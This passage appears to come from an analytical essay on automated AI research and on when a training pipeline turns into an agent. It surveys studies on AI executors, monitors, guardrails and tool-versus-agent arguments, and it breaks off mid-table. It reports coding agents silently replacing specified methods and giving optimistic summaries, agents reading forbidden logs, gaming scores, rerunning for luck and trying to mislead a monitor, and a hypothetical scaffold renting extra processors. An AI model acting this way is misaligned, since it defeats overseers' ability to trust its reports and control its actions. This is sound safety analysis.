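The robots at Ginkgo and the A-Lab followed procedures that people had written. Research on training methods is harder to automate this way, because a new idea often needs new code. In the study of 43 researchers, people wrote that code. Chenglei Si, who led that study, then built a system in which a language model writes it. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which takes a batch of ideas in ordinary English, writes a program for each one, runs it and returns a score. Language models also supplied the ideas, so the results are evidence about automated execution, not about the recommendations of a trustworthy predictor.

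### From an idea to a score

The executor consists of an Implementer, which uses a language model, and a Scheduler and a Worker, which form an ordinary scripted pipeline. The Implementer gives the model the idea and a working baseline program and prompts it for ten alternative sets of edits. If a set cannot be applied to the baseline program, the Implementer returns the error message to the model, which can revise its edits up to twice. The Implementer keeps the first set that can be applied. The Scheduler looks for new programs at regular intervals, checks what hardware each one needs and prepares a job. The Worker, a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), runs the job and saves the results with the idea, the code and the log.

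Keeping the first edits that fit could favour simplified versions of an idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the sets of edits implement the full idea and fit 50 per cent of the time, while the other half implement a simpler version and fit 90 per cent of the time. The Implementer would then keep a simplified version 64 per cent of the time.

Si and colleagues tested the executor in two research environments, each with a baseline program, fixed data and a measure of success:

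- In the pre-training environment, the program trains a small language model with 124 million parameters from scratch. Each run lasts 25 minutes, and the measure is validation loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The baseline reaches 3.255.
- In the post-training environment, the program improves the mathematical reasoning of an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, and reaches 48.0 per cent accuracy.

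The language model could change almost anything about the training, but not the test. During early development, some programs gave the small model access to the words it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues made the pre-training test reveal one word at a time. They also put the post-training test in a file that the executor could neither read nor change.

### What counted as a completed run

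A run counted as complete if it produced a valid result other than zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 84 per cent of its own 50 ideas in the post-training environment and 90 per cent in the pre-training environment. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded 90 per cent in pre-training, while GPT-5 completed significantly fewer of its own ideas than either Claude model. Most failures came from complicated changes or from software the system did not have installed.

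The completion rate depended heavily on the executor. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, it completed only 42 per cent of them in post-training and 78 per cent in pre-training. Claude may have filled the gaps in its own ideas more easily, or it may have been better at writing edits for these programs. Si and colleagues did not give GPT-5's ideas to Claude, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The answer matters for the Scientist AI proposal, because a predictor would always depend on somebody else to carry out its specification. Newer models would probably complete more of the ideas, regardless of their source.

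A program can produce a valid score without implementing the idea it came from. Si and colleagues describe no check for this, though the earlier study with human executors included faithfulness ratings.

### Completed runs that did not test the idea

Si and colleagues published the full code for four post-training ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In two of them, the central mechanism does nothing.

One idea was to find the tokens that contributed most to a correct answer and give them more weight in training. The code uses the model's attention weights, which show how much each token draws on the others. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, the code calculates the importance of token i as

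Σⱼ aᵢⱼ.

But attention weights are proportions, so this sum is 1 for every token. The code then multiplies the training loss by one plus the importance, which doubles it for every token. The doubling has almost no effect, because the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights) divides each step by the typical size of recent ones. The run was therefore close to a repeat of the baseline. It scored 45.2 per cent, and a predictor trained on the record would learn that weighting important tokens slightly hurts performance.

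Another idea was to reward the model for solving differently worded versions of a problem consistently. The code can measure consistency only when it receives several versions together, but the training program passes them one at a time, so the bonus is always zero. A rewording rule meant to rename a variable also replaces every n in the text with m, which turns "Find the integer n" into "Fimd the imteger m". The run still scored 56.2 per cent, eight points above the baseline, probably because the same edits switched to a simpler training objective and raised the learning rate. Those changes helped many of Claude's other ideas.

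A third program did implement its idea of rewarding answers for differing from other answers to the same problem. Accuracy fell to 19.2 per cent, probably because the bonus went to wrong answers as well as right ones. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, only the bonus distinguishes them, and GRPO magnifies that small difference into a full-strength training signal. This is a real negative result, but its log entry looks just like those of the two faulty runs.

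An executor can have a high completion rate and still follow specifications poorly, as these four examples show. They were chosen for illustration, so we cannot tell from them how common such faults are.

The damage from a wrong description depends on the purpose of the experiment. An engineer who wants the most accurate model can use a program that scores well even if its description is wrong. But the description must be right if a researcher wants to know whether consistency training works, or if a predictor will learn from the result.

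### Feeding the scores back

Si and colleagues next used the scores to guide an evolutionary search. The language model generated a batch of ideas, the executor scored them, and the model received a selection of the results before generating the next batch. Some new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and others had to differ from earlier ideas. The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round in post-training and 80 in pre-training. The consistency idea, which scored 56.2 per cent, would have counted as a success to build on.

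| | Baseline | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training result came from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The pre-training record came from a public competition in which specialists improved on one another's work, and the search fell far short of it. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning methods would also work on larger models or other data.

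Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best post-training result by switching to an objective that the baseline program already offered and tuning the settings. Si and colleagues classed 41 per cent of that model's post-training ideas as changes of this kind. A person or a predictor could have specified such changes in a configuration file, and a scripted pipeline could have run them without new code or a learned executor.

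Reinforcement learning was less successful. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose better ideas, using the executor's score as the reward and giving zero to ideas that failed to run. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the pre-training task, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

The average reward could have risen because more ideas ran, without any idea getting better. In pre-training the reward is one divided by the loss, so matching the baseline earns 1/3.255, or about 0.307. If every completed idea had only matched the baseline, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63 per cent of ideas ran, and an average of 0.246 would mean that 80 per cent did. The changes in the model's behaviour fit this explanation. Its reasoning became shorter, and ideas that followed shorter reasoning ran more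 often. It also proposed more versions of two simple changes, which were adjusting how the network rescales its internal numbers and averaging the weights from different points in training. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end.

Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising repetition, but saw no clear gains. The model had learned to propose ideas the executor could run. This kind of training would break Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The experiment shows a practical reason for the rule that applies even if the model has no hidden aims.

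### When the coding model changes the plan

The Implementer writes its edits before the run and takes no further part. A coding agent that stays in charge during the run has more opportunities to depart from the plan. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the plans, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code carried them out. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

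All three failures involved what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, in which the coding agent meets an obstacle and replaces the specified method with a simpler or more familiar one. One project was designed to test a world model (a network that learns to simulate its environment) combined with a method for planning ahead by searching a tree of possible actions. When training hit a time limit with 1 per cent of the steps complete, the agent treated the delay as a bug. It rewrote the program to use a standard method without the tree search and described the replacement as "vastly more efficient".

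The agent produced a working program for a different experiment. A scripted pipeline would have stopped at the time limit, and somebody would have noticed. In another project, an error in reproducing an existing method led to a series of simplifications, none of which fixed it. The plan for that project was also faulty, because it called for training on a fixed dataset although the method has to collect new data as it learns. An executor could not have followed the plan exactly and should have sent it back.

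The agent did not reliably follow written instructions. The plan told it to search for the latest version of a software library, but it installed an old one without searching. It kept using an outdated command even though it had the current documentation, and it made up hyperparameters instead of looking up the ones in the plan. The models that evaluated the results often missed these departures because they tended to read the agent's optimistic summaries instead of the raw logs.

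Trehan and Chopra's study covered only four projects, used models from 2025, and did not count how often each fault occurred. But reports from later in 2026 describe similar behaviour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists instruction drift among five causes of failure, although the agents in its two case studies could debug programs and manage large computing jobs without help. *Agon* (2026), a report on a large automated research system, notes that such a discrepancy is "invisible unless someone compares the implemented code against the plan".

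Trehan and Chopra's remedy was to separate writing the code from running it, and to check the code in between. Si and colleagues' system already has that separation, but it checks only whether the edits fit the existing code. The specification should also tell the executor when to stop and report an obstacle, because an executor that can only finish the run or fix an error has a reason to change the experiment.

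### ARIA's Technician

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, built a test system called Albert in which a separate role carries out the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, placed Albert in simulated worlds with invented laws of nature, which it had to discover by experiment. After an initial exploration, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries it out with the three to six instruments available. The Technician is instructed to follow the research plan and not invent one. When the records grow too long, a Chronicler summarises them.

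Rowstron and Chadha divided the roles mainly so that they could tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a poor choice of experiment, weak execution or lost information. A team using a predictor would want to be able to do this too. But the instruction does not make the Technician a narrow tool. The language model in that role is as capable of forming hypotheses and plans as when it plays the Theorist, although it is instructed not to. Claude Code's behaviour in Trehan and Chopra's projects shows how such an instruction can fail when a task becomes difficult.

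In ARIA's early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of discovering the laws themselves. Rowstron and Chadha isolated each run so that agents could not reach the old logs, rather than relying on telling them to stop.

The limited set of instruments therefore narrows the Technician more than the instruction does. If it can only set a temperature and read a measurement, it may choose the wrong temperature, but it cannot train a new model. Letting it write code removes much of that protection. In a separate test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds, and some versions could write their own programs. Each model used its own research strategy, even though Albert looked like a tool for carrying out experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 often wrote small scripts to check promising mixtures, while Google's Gemini 3.1 tended to build large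 optimisers that used many more experiments and often ran out of time.

By this standard, the Implementer is only partly narrow. It cannot launch a second experiment, see the results or alter the test, but its edits can contain almost any training code. A team that wanted a narrower executor could let it choose only from approved functions and settings, but this would exclude ideas that need something new. The team could also give the executor plans that contain an impossible step and count how often it stops and how often it improvises. Even if the executor reliably stopped, the larger system around it might still act as an agent.

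### What removing people gains

The best evidence for automation in safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with harmful requests, in small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

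Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the results to choose its next method. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

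c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives c = 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so neglecting any one benchmark lowered it sharply. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32.

Unlike Si and colleagues, Chen and colleagues checked whether the code matched its written description. The agent had to state the method, data and settings in the short paper before training, and could not change the paper afterwards. A monitor, also a language model, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail. Any later edit to the code required a new approval. This check would suit a predictor's specifications too, although here the same agent wrote both the description and the code. The check does not guarantee a match, and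 when Chen and colleagues analysed the size of the training sets, they warned that the papers might not match what the code had loaded.

The agents improved the benchmark scores for all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the researchers received $150.

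The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their proposals, while the agents learned from about 150 scored methods per fault. The agents' figure is also the highest of those 150 scores, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

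The study did not test people as executors, since the researchers only proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents' advantage came more from fast repetition than from the starting idea. A laboratory loses that speed when a person has to carry out every run.

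The results have other limits:

- Success means a better score on a benchmark or automated audit. Agents that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71 per cent of its gap, but made one related benchmark worse and barely improved another.
- The check for lost abilities was loose and could miss a drop of around ten points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.
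- Refusing more requests is an easy way to look safe. In a larger experiment that targeted ten kinds of harm together, the highest-scoring version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 48, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 22.
- A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In most of these cases the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

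They also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for it and raised its alignment score to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same type of automated audit that produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than a test the agents had not worked towards.

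### Is human execution too slow?

One argument against relying on human executors is that there are too few people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment research, which has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their agents studied how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Anthropic reports that the agents did a total of 800 hours of research for about $18,000 and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. If developers use such agents to make AI more capable while safety teams wait for people to run experiments, safety research could fall behind.

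How much time automation saves depends on the length of the training job. Let h be the hours a person needs to prepare and start a run, a the hours an agent needs, and r the length of the run itself. Automation then speeds up each round by a factor of

(h + r) / (a + r).

Suppose a person needs eight hours to set up an experiment and an agent needs 15 minutes. If the experiment then runs for 30 minutes, like those of Chen and colleagues, the agent finishes about 11 times as fast, including the run. If it runs for two weeks, the agent saves about 2 per cent of the total time. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to appear only in long runs, where the agent would lose most of its speed advantage. Their results and those of Wen, Qiu and colleagues also come from problems that suit automation unusually well, because every attempt gets a clear score.

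Supporters of the Scientist AI can reply that a good predictor would reduce the number of experiments needed. If it found the informative ones, people might have time to run them. Nobody has measured this saving for a Scientist AI, and the evidence from language models is indirect:

- Si and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same budget of up to 240 pre-training ideas in two forms. Ideas that drew on earlier results did significantly better than ideas proposed without them. So choosing well makes each run more valuable, but the model needed quick access to the results, which the Scientist AI would normally have to wait for.
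- In ARIA's test with 40 compounds, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average when it could write code and Gemini 3.1 used about 159. Gemini found better materials on average, however, so part of GPT-5.4's saving came at the expense of quality.
- Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception from different points in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Many of the later experiments may therefore have added little safety. The same pattern appeared for prompt injection, but the comparison covers only those two faults.

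These findings make it plausible that a laboratory could manage with several times fewer runs. It could also use forecasts of which idea will win, such as those of Wen, Si and colleagues, to remove some weak candidates. But this reply is incomplete because a competitor with automated executors could use the same predictor. Both laboratories would then need fewer experiments, and the automated one would still finish each sooner. A better predictor can make human execution fast enough to be useful, but still slower than automated execution.

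A laboratory could also have people approve experiments and automate the rest. At ten minutes each, reading 150 method descriptions would take 25 hours, far less than writing and running 150 programs by hand. A scripted pipeline could run the experiments that only change existing settings, and a language model could write the code for the others. The approver would then depend on the monitor to confirm that the code matched the description. Chen and colleagues' eight attempts to mislead the reviewer show that this check has to withstand deliberate evasion as well as mistakes.

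## When a training pipeline becomes an agent

A closed loop can be much simpler than Chen and colleagues' system, in which automated researchers worked in teams with a monitor and several benchmarks. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small program that lets a coding agent experiment on a language model overnight, using one graphics processor. An ordinary language model proposes the changes, not a trustworthy predictor, so the case is evidence only about the loop.

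The project's documentation, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), describes three files that matter:

- prepare.py downloads the training data and contains the evaluation. Nobody is supposed to change it.
- train.py contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- program.md contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. The human edits this file and leaves the Python code alone.

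In each round the agent edits train.py, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score improves. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. The agent completes about 12 runs an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The fixed time makes runs on one machine comparable, whatever the agent changed. Karpathy acknowledges that results from different machines can't be compared, because a faster processor does more training in five minutes.

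Garry's List, a technology site, reproduces the project's chart of one session, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Some of those could be luck. If no change had any effect and the scores varied only at random, the chance that a given run beat every earlier one would be one in two for the first change, one in three for the second, and so on. The expected number of kept changes would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 ≈ 4.

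Fifteen is far more than four, so most of the improvements were probably real. The comparison is rough, because the agent is also instructed to keep changes that simplify the code without hurting the score.

Fortune (2026) reports that an industry analyst gave the name "the Karpathy Loop" to the pattern of having one file to change, one measurable score and a fixed time per experiment. According to Fortune, the instructions also specify when the agent should stop and report. However, a guide by the software vendor Verdent quotes the words "NEVER STOP" from the same instructions. The two accounts may concern different limits, since each run ends after five minutes even if the loop continues until somebody interrupts it.

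Fortune reports that some critics thought Karpathy had done little more than rediscover older methods. Software has tuned training settings automatically for years, but only by searching a list of options that a person wrote. Karpathy's agent can try any change it can express in code.

The limits on the agent are weaker than the three-file design suggests. Karpathy tells users to start the coding agent in the project's folder and "disable all permissions", which presumably means the prompts that make it ask before acting. If so, the rule against changing prepare.py is only an instruction to a language model. Si and colleagues instead put their post-training test in a file that their executor could not read or change.

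### From one job to a closed loop

Most laboratories would move from a hand-started training job to an overnight loop gradually, adding one convenience at a time, each sensible by itself. Suppose the team with the medical fine-tuning experiment does this without changing the predictor. The table shows the pipeline at each stage.

| What the team adds | Who picks the next action | What persists between runs | Does the software select by results? | What the software can touch |
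|---|---|---|---|---|
| A submitted job | A person | The output files | No | One job |
| Automatic retries | A person, apart from repeats | A count of attempts | Not if only crashes cause a retry | The same job again |
| A fixed sweep | A person, in advance | The list of settings left to run | No | Every job on the list |
| Early stopping | A fixed rule | The scores so far | Yes, it ends weak runs | Any running job on the list |
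| An optimiser | The optimiser | All settings tried and their scores | Yes | Any setting within its ranges |
| Results returned to the predictor | A person, from the predictor's proposals | A log of proposals and results | It ranks proposals by predicted results | Whatever the person approves |
| Runs without approval | The scaffold, from the same proposals | The same log | Yes | Any experiment the scripts can run |
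| Permission to edit code or obtain computing power | The scaffold | The log and the altered code | Yes | Its own scripts and any machine it can reach |

Retries are harmless if the script repeats only jobs that crashed. But suppose an engineer assumes that any job showing no rise in deception must have gone wrong, and tells the script to rerun it, for up to three attempts in all. The script has no goal of its own, but this rule selects for one outcome. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a single run shows a rise 20 per cent of the time even if false medical training does not spread deception. With three attempts, the figure is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A reported rise should then increase the probability of the spread theory from 50 per cent to only 67, compared with 82 for a single run.

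Early stopping saves computing time. If 16 settings each need a four-hour run, and a script ends the worse half of the remaining runs after each of the first three hours, the sweep takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 processor-hours instead of 64. The script responds to results, as a thermostat responds to temperature, but it can only end jobs that a person chose to start, so it is still a scripted pipeline.

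A training pipeline becomes an agentic system in a weak sense when an optimiser chooses its settings, because it then pursues a goal through actions. The optimiser uses the results so far to estimate which untried settings might score better, and launches them. The goal can be a bad one: if the team asks for the settings that give the largest gap in deception between the two copies, the optimiser will search for the training recipe that makes the most deceptive model. This is tolerable because the optimiser's only information is a table of numbers, and it can change only a few settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say they think people might safely operate a narrow agent, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, if its limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough.

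Returning results to the predictor supplies the knowledge that the optimiser lacked, and also supplies memory. The predictor is meant to start afresh with each question, so that identical questions get identical answers. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a protection against hidden goals, which need somewhere to persist. But the scaffold can paste the whole log into every question, so the system has a record of every experiment even though the predictor itself retains nothing between questions.

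In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that to convert the Scientist AI into an agent, one could "feed the AI's own outputs and new observations back into the next query". They say this is precisely what they want to avoid when the system is supposed to be non-agentic. Elsewhere they describe a user who makes the conversion by accident, with a program that repeatedly queries the AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answer.

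While a person chooses among the proposals, it is reasonable to call the team the agent and the predictor its adviser. That description no longer fits once the scaffold runs the top proposal by itself. The system then has a goal, which is whatever the scaffold ranks proposals by. It acts by starting training jobs, adapts to what it observes, and draws on all the predictor's knowledge. It therefore meets the definition of an agentic system used here, although the predictor's weights are unchanged and the software change may be only the deletion of one line that waited for a person's reply.

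Permission to edit code or obtain computing power greatly expands what an agent can do, but it doesn't turn a training pipeline into an agent. Karpathy's program runs in a closed loop and is allowed to edit code, but it has only one processor.

### How honest forecasts become actions

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very few additions. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio explained that one can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about many actions yields a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. Bengio also said that an agentic version of the Scientist AI was the next step after the guardrail, and that earlier presentations had overemphasized that the system was non-agentic.

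In its simplest form, the scaffold picks the action

a* = arg maxₐ Q(g | h, do(a)),

where Q is the predictor's probability, g is the goal, h is the history in the log, and do(a) means that the scaffold carries out action a. Suppose the goal is a clear answer about the spread of deception by Friday. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that success and safety are independent.

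| Next action | Chance of a clear answer | Chance of no harm | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with new seeds | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Run the experiment on a larger model | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Rent 50 more processors on the company's account and run everything | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

A scaffold that selects actions only by how likely they are to achieve the goal rents the processors. This can happen even though nobody gave the system a desire for resources, and every forecast in the table could be honest. Resources help with most goals, so a rule that picks the most promising action will often pick one that acquires them. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that choosing plans with a high probability of success might mimic maximising a reward.

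In this example, the scaffold still rents the processors when the question covers both goals at once, because a large gain in success can outweigh a loss of safety in the joint probability. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm would leave only the first two rows, and the scaffold would then choose the larger model. Bengio's agent may well use such a limit together with the joint question, but a team that built its own scaffold from the short description would have to know to add the limit.

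So the same predictor could be part of three systems that behave differently, depending on a few lines of code around it. A safety review of the predictor alone would find no difference between them.

### The audited scaffold and the limits of the proof

By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had argued that any agency the system needs belongs in the scaffold, written as explicit code that people can audit and that the predictor, acting as a guardrail, can block. The predictor would still get consequence-invariant training, so it would have no incentive to influence what the scaffold does with its answers.

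The scaffold must make all its choices by the same audited criteria it uses to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. It may, for example, choose between possible answers by how well they fit a fixed dataset or by their results on a fixed set of tests. In an experimental pipeline, one such criterion would be "run the proposal with the highest information gain among those below the risk limit". Karpathy's program.md is easy to read but harder to audit, because its effect depends on how a language model interprets it after 60 experiments.

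Readable code still does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. The rule that led the scaffold to rent 50 processors fits on one line, and an auditor could understand it completely without foreseeing the rental. To foresee it, the auditor would have to know which actions the scaffold can consider and what the predictor will predict for each. This is feasible when the actions are a short list of training settings, but not when a language model writes the list. In that case, the audit can cover only the limits on what the scaffold may do.

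The 2026 paper allows more information to be fed back than the 2025 one does. A scaffold may search the web, query a database or run code to improve the answer to the current question. The results may enter only as context for that question, and new documents must first go through the step that separates facts from claims. Nothing may train the predictor to steer the world through its requests. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it must be judged by how much it improves predictions, not by its effects on the world.

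A database lookup easily meets these conditions. An experiment is a harder case because it gives the predictor information but also creates something new, such as a model trained to deceive. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this case. One reasonable reading is that the training job is an action of the scaffold, and that the guardrail must judge it by the harm it could do, however useful the information would be.

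The mathematics of the 2026 paper assumes that nothing happens when the guardrail withholds a prediction, but Bengio and colleagues note that an agentic system would need a safe default action instead. For example, if the scaffold requests a prediction to decide whether to end a training job that is going wrong, and the guardrail withholds it, the job keeps running. The team has to decide beforehand whether to continue, pause or delete the job in that case, and pausing it may disrupt other jobs that depend on it.

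The safety theorem covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe their requirement of audited criteria as sufficient for the paper's own analysis. They leave it to future work to determine what any acceptable scaffold would need and to build safety cases for agentic ones. A laboratory that put a Scientist AI inside a closed experimental loop could therefore cite the theorem for the predictor, but it would need a separate argument for the loop, and nobody has yet published one.

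### The dispute over tools and agents

People were arguing about this long before language models could write code. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The forum post *Tools versus agents* quotes the definitions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions, while an agent carries out A.

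Karnofsky's example, in the passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. He calls it far more intelligent than a person at planning routes, yet it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It shows a route, and the driver can ignore it.

*Tools versus agents* tests the distinction with an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, while a person who read a tool's summary would reject it. Human review works here because the fault is obvious. It would work less well for a 400-line training script with one bad line, which is closer to most of the executors' errors described earlier.

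On Karnofsky's definitions, a tool and an agent can contain the same planner, and they differ only in whether the system carries out the chosen action or reports it to a person. A Scientist AI predictor does less than such a tool, because it gives probabilities and does not search for the best action. The experiment generator in the same proposal does search, looking for the experiment with the highest expected information gain. It is therefore much closer to Karnofsky's tool, and somebody could turn it into an agent by connecting its output to a job queue that runs the experiments.

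*Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, describes a weakness in tools that plan. If a tool is asked for the best plan within its owner's resources, those resources include the AI itself. It may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan may be to let it act. In the laboratory, an experiment generator asked how to learn the most in a month could correctly answer that the team should stop approving runs by hand, because reviewing takes longer than training. The generator could give that advice without wanting freedom. A team can avoid some of this by asking only for experiments, not for improvements to the team's own procedures.

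Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful commercially because they don't need people to carry out their advice. They also become more intelligent, because deciding which data to study, which experiments to run and how to design a network are also actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will learn faster. Karpathy's program fits the second argument closely, because it only chooses network designs and training settings.

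The argument explains why laboratories will feel pressure to close the loop, but it doesn't establish that every useful system must have wide powers. There is a lot of room between pure advice and full autonomy, since actions range from adjusting a learning rate to renting a data centre. Automated trading programs, for instance, place orders without approval for each one, but their owners limit what they can trade and how much they can lose. Much of the ability of current AI also comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no actions. An agent may need only a small decision-making component added to a strong predictor, which is roughly the design that Bengio and colleagues now favour.

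Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* instead describes advanced AI as many services that each do a limited task, and developing new services is one of those tasks. Such a collection could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent without being one. In an experiment, one service would propose a run, another would write the code, another would execute it and another would score the results, with each stopping once its task was done.

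A system made of limited parts is not necessarily limited itself, however. Each run in Karpathy's program ends after five minutes, but the loop continues all night. If the scoring service sends its output to the proposing service with no person in between, the two form a closed loop. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about the danger of agents was "assumed, not debated". It replies that this danger accompanies nearly every approach, since anybody who can build a well-behaved agent can probably build a badly behaved one by the same methods. The danger is therefore a poor reason to reject research on tools in particular.

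### Does agency depend on how people use the answers?

A more basic objection is that no system is a tool or an agent in itself. A network trained to rate chess moves as good or bad is a classifier. If a program plays whichever move the network rates highest, the two together are a chess player that tries to win, though the network hasn't changed. On this view, an AI whose recommended experiments people always run is just as much an agent as one that runs them itself.

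Bengio and colleagues accept that even a language model trained only to predict text becomes goal-directed if a scaffold writes a goal into its prompt and acts on its output. But it does not follow that a predictor is as dangerous as an agent whenever people act on its answers. An honest predictor's answers depend on what is true, whereas an agent chooses its outputs to bring something about and will choose different ones if people start to use them differently.

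To test for this difference, the team can truthfully tell the predictor that the team will run whichever of two experiments gets the higher rating for information gain, and record the ratings. The team then tells the predictor that the team will run the one with the lower rating. If one experiment would yield 0.40 bits and the other 0.10, an honest predictor should give the same two figures both times. An AI trying to get the 0.10-bit experiment run would have a reason to swap the figures the first time but not the second. Predictors and agents therefore still differ when people act on their answers. The test would not expose a hidden agent that recognised it as a test, and it does not suit questions where the forecast itself changes the outcome.

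The team can test the whole pipeline in the same way with a different disturbance, such as taking away the processor that the next job needs. A submitted job fails with an error message. An optimiser launches its next setting and fails again. A closed loop whose scaffold considers a wide range of actions may still reach its goal by proposing a smaller model, a less demanding test or another machine. The more ways a system finds around an obstacle, the more strongly it pursues its goal, even if the predictor at its centre would pass the test with the two ratings. Both tests are needed to check the predictor as well as what the team has built around it.

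### Can human approval mark the boundary?

If the loop closes when people stop approving runs, the obvious remedy is to keep them approving, but the number of runs makes this difficult. Karpathy designed the program so that the agent changes only one file, partly to keep its edits reviewable. Even so, reviewing 100 proposals from one night at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

The total understates the delay, because a reviewer cannot read the agent's proposals in advance. Each one depends on whether the agent kept the last change. With ten minutes of review before each five-minute run, a round takes 15 minutes, so an eight-hour working day allows 32 runs. The unattended program would complete about 96 in the same time.

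Reading only the changes that the agent kept would be much quicker, taking two and a half hours for the session with 15 kept changes. This protects the final model, but the discarded changes have already run by then. If one of them deleted files or sent data elsewhere, discarding it would not undo the damage. Reviewing changes one by one can also be misleading, because an early edit might add a harmless-looking function for saving files that an edit ten rounds later uses to overwrite the evaluation.

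A team can also approve runs in batches, or approve a budget and let the system choose the runs within it. The table compares the options for 100 five-minute runs. It assumes that a batch of ten related proposals takes half an hour to review and a budget takes one hour.

| | Approve each run | Approve batches of ten | Approve a fixed budget |
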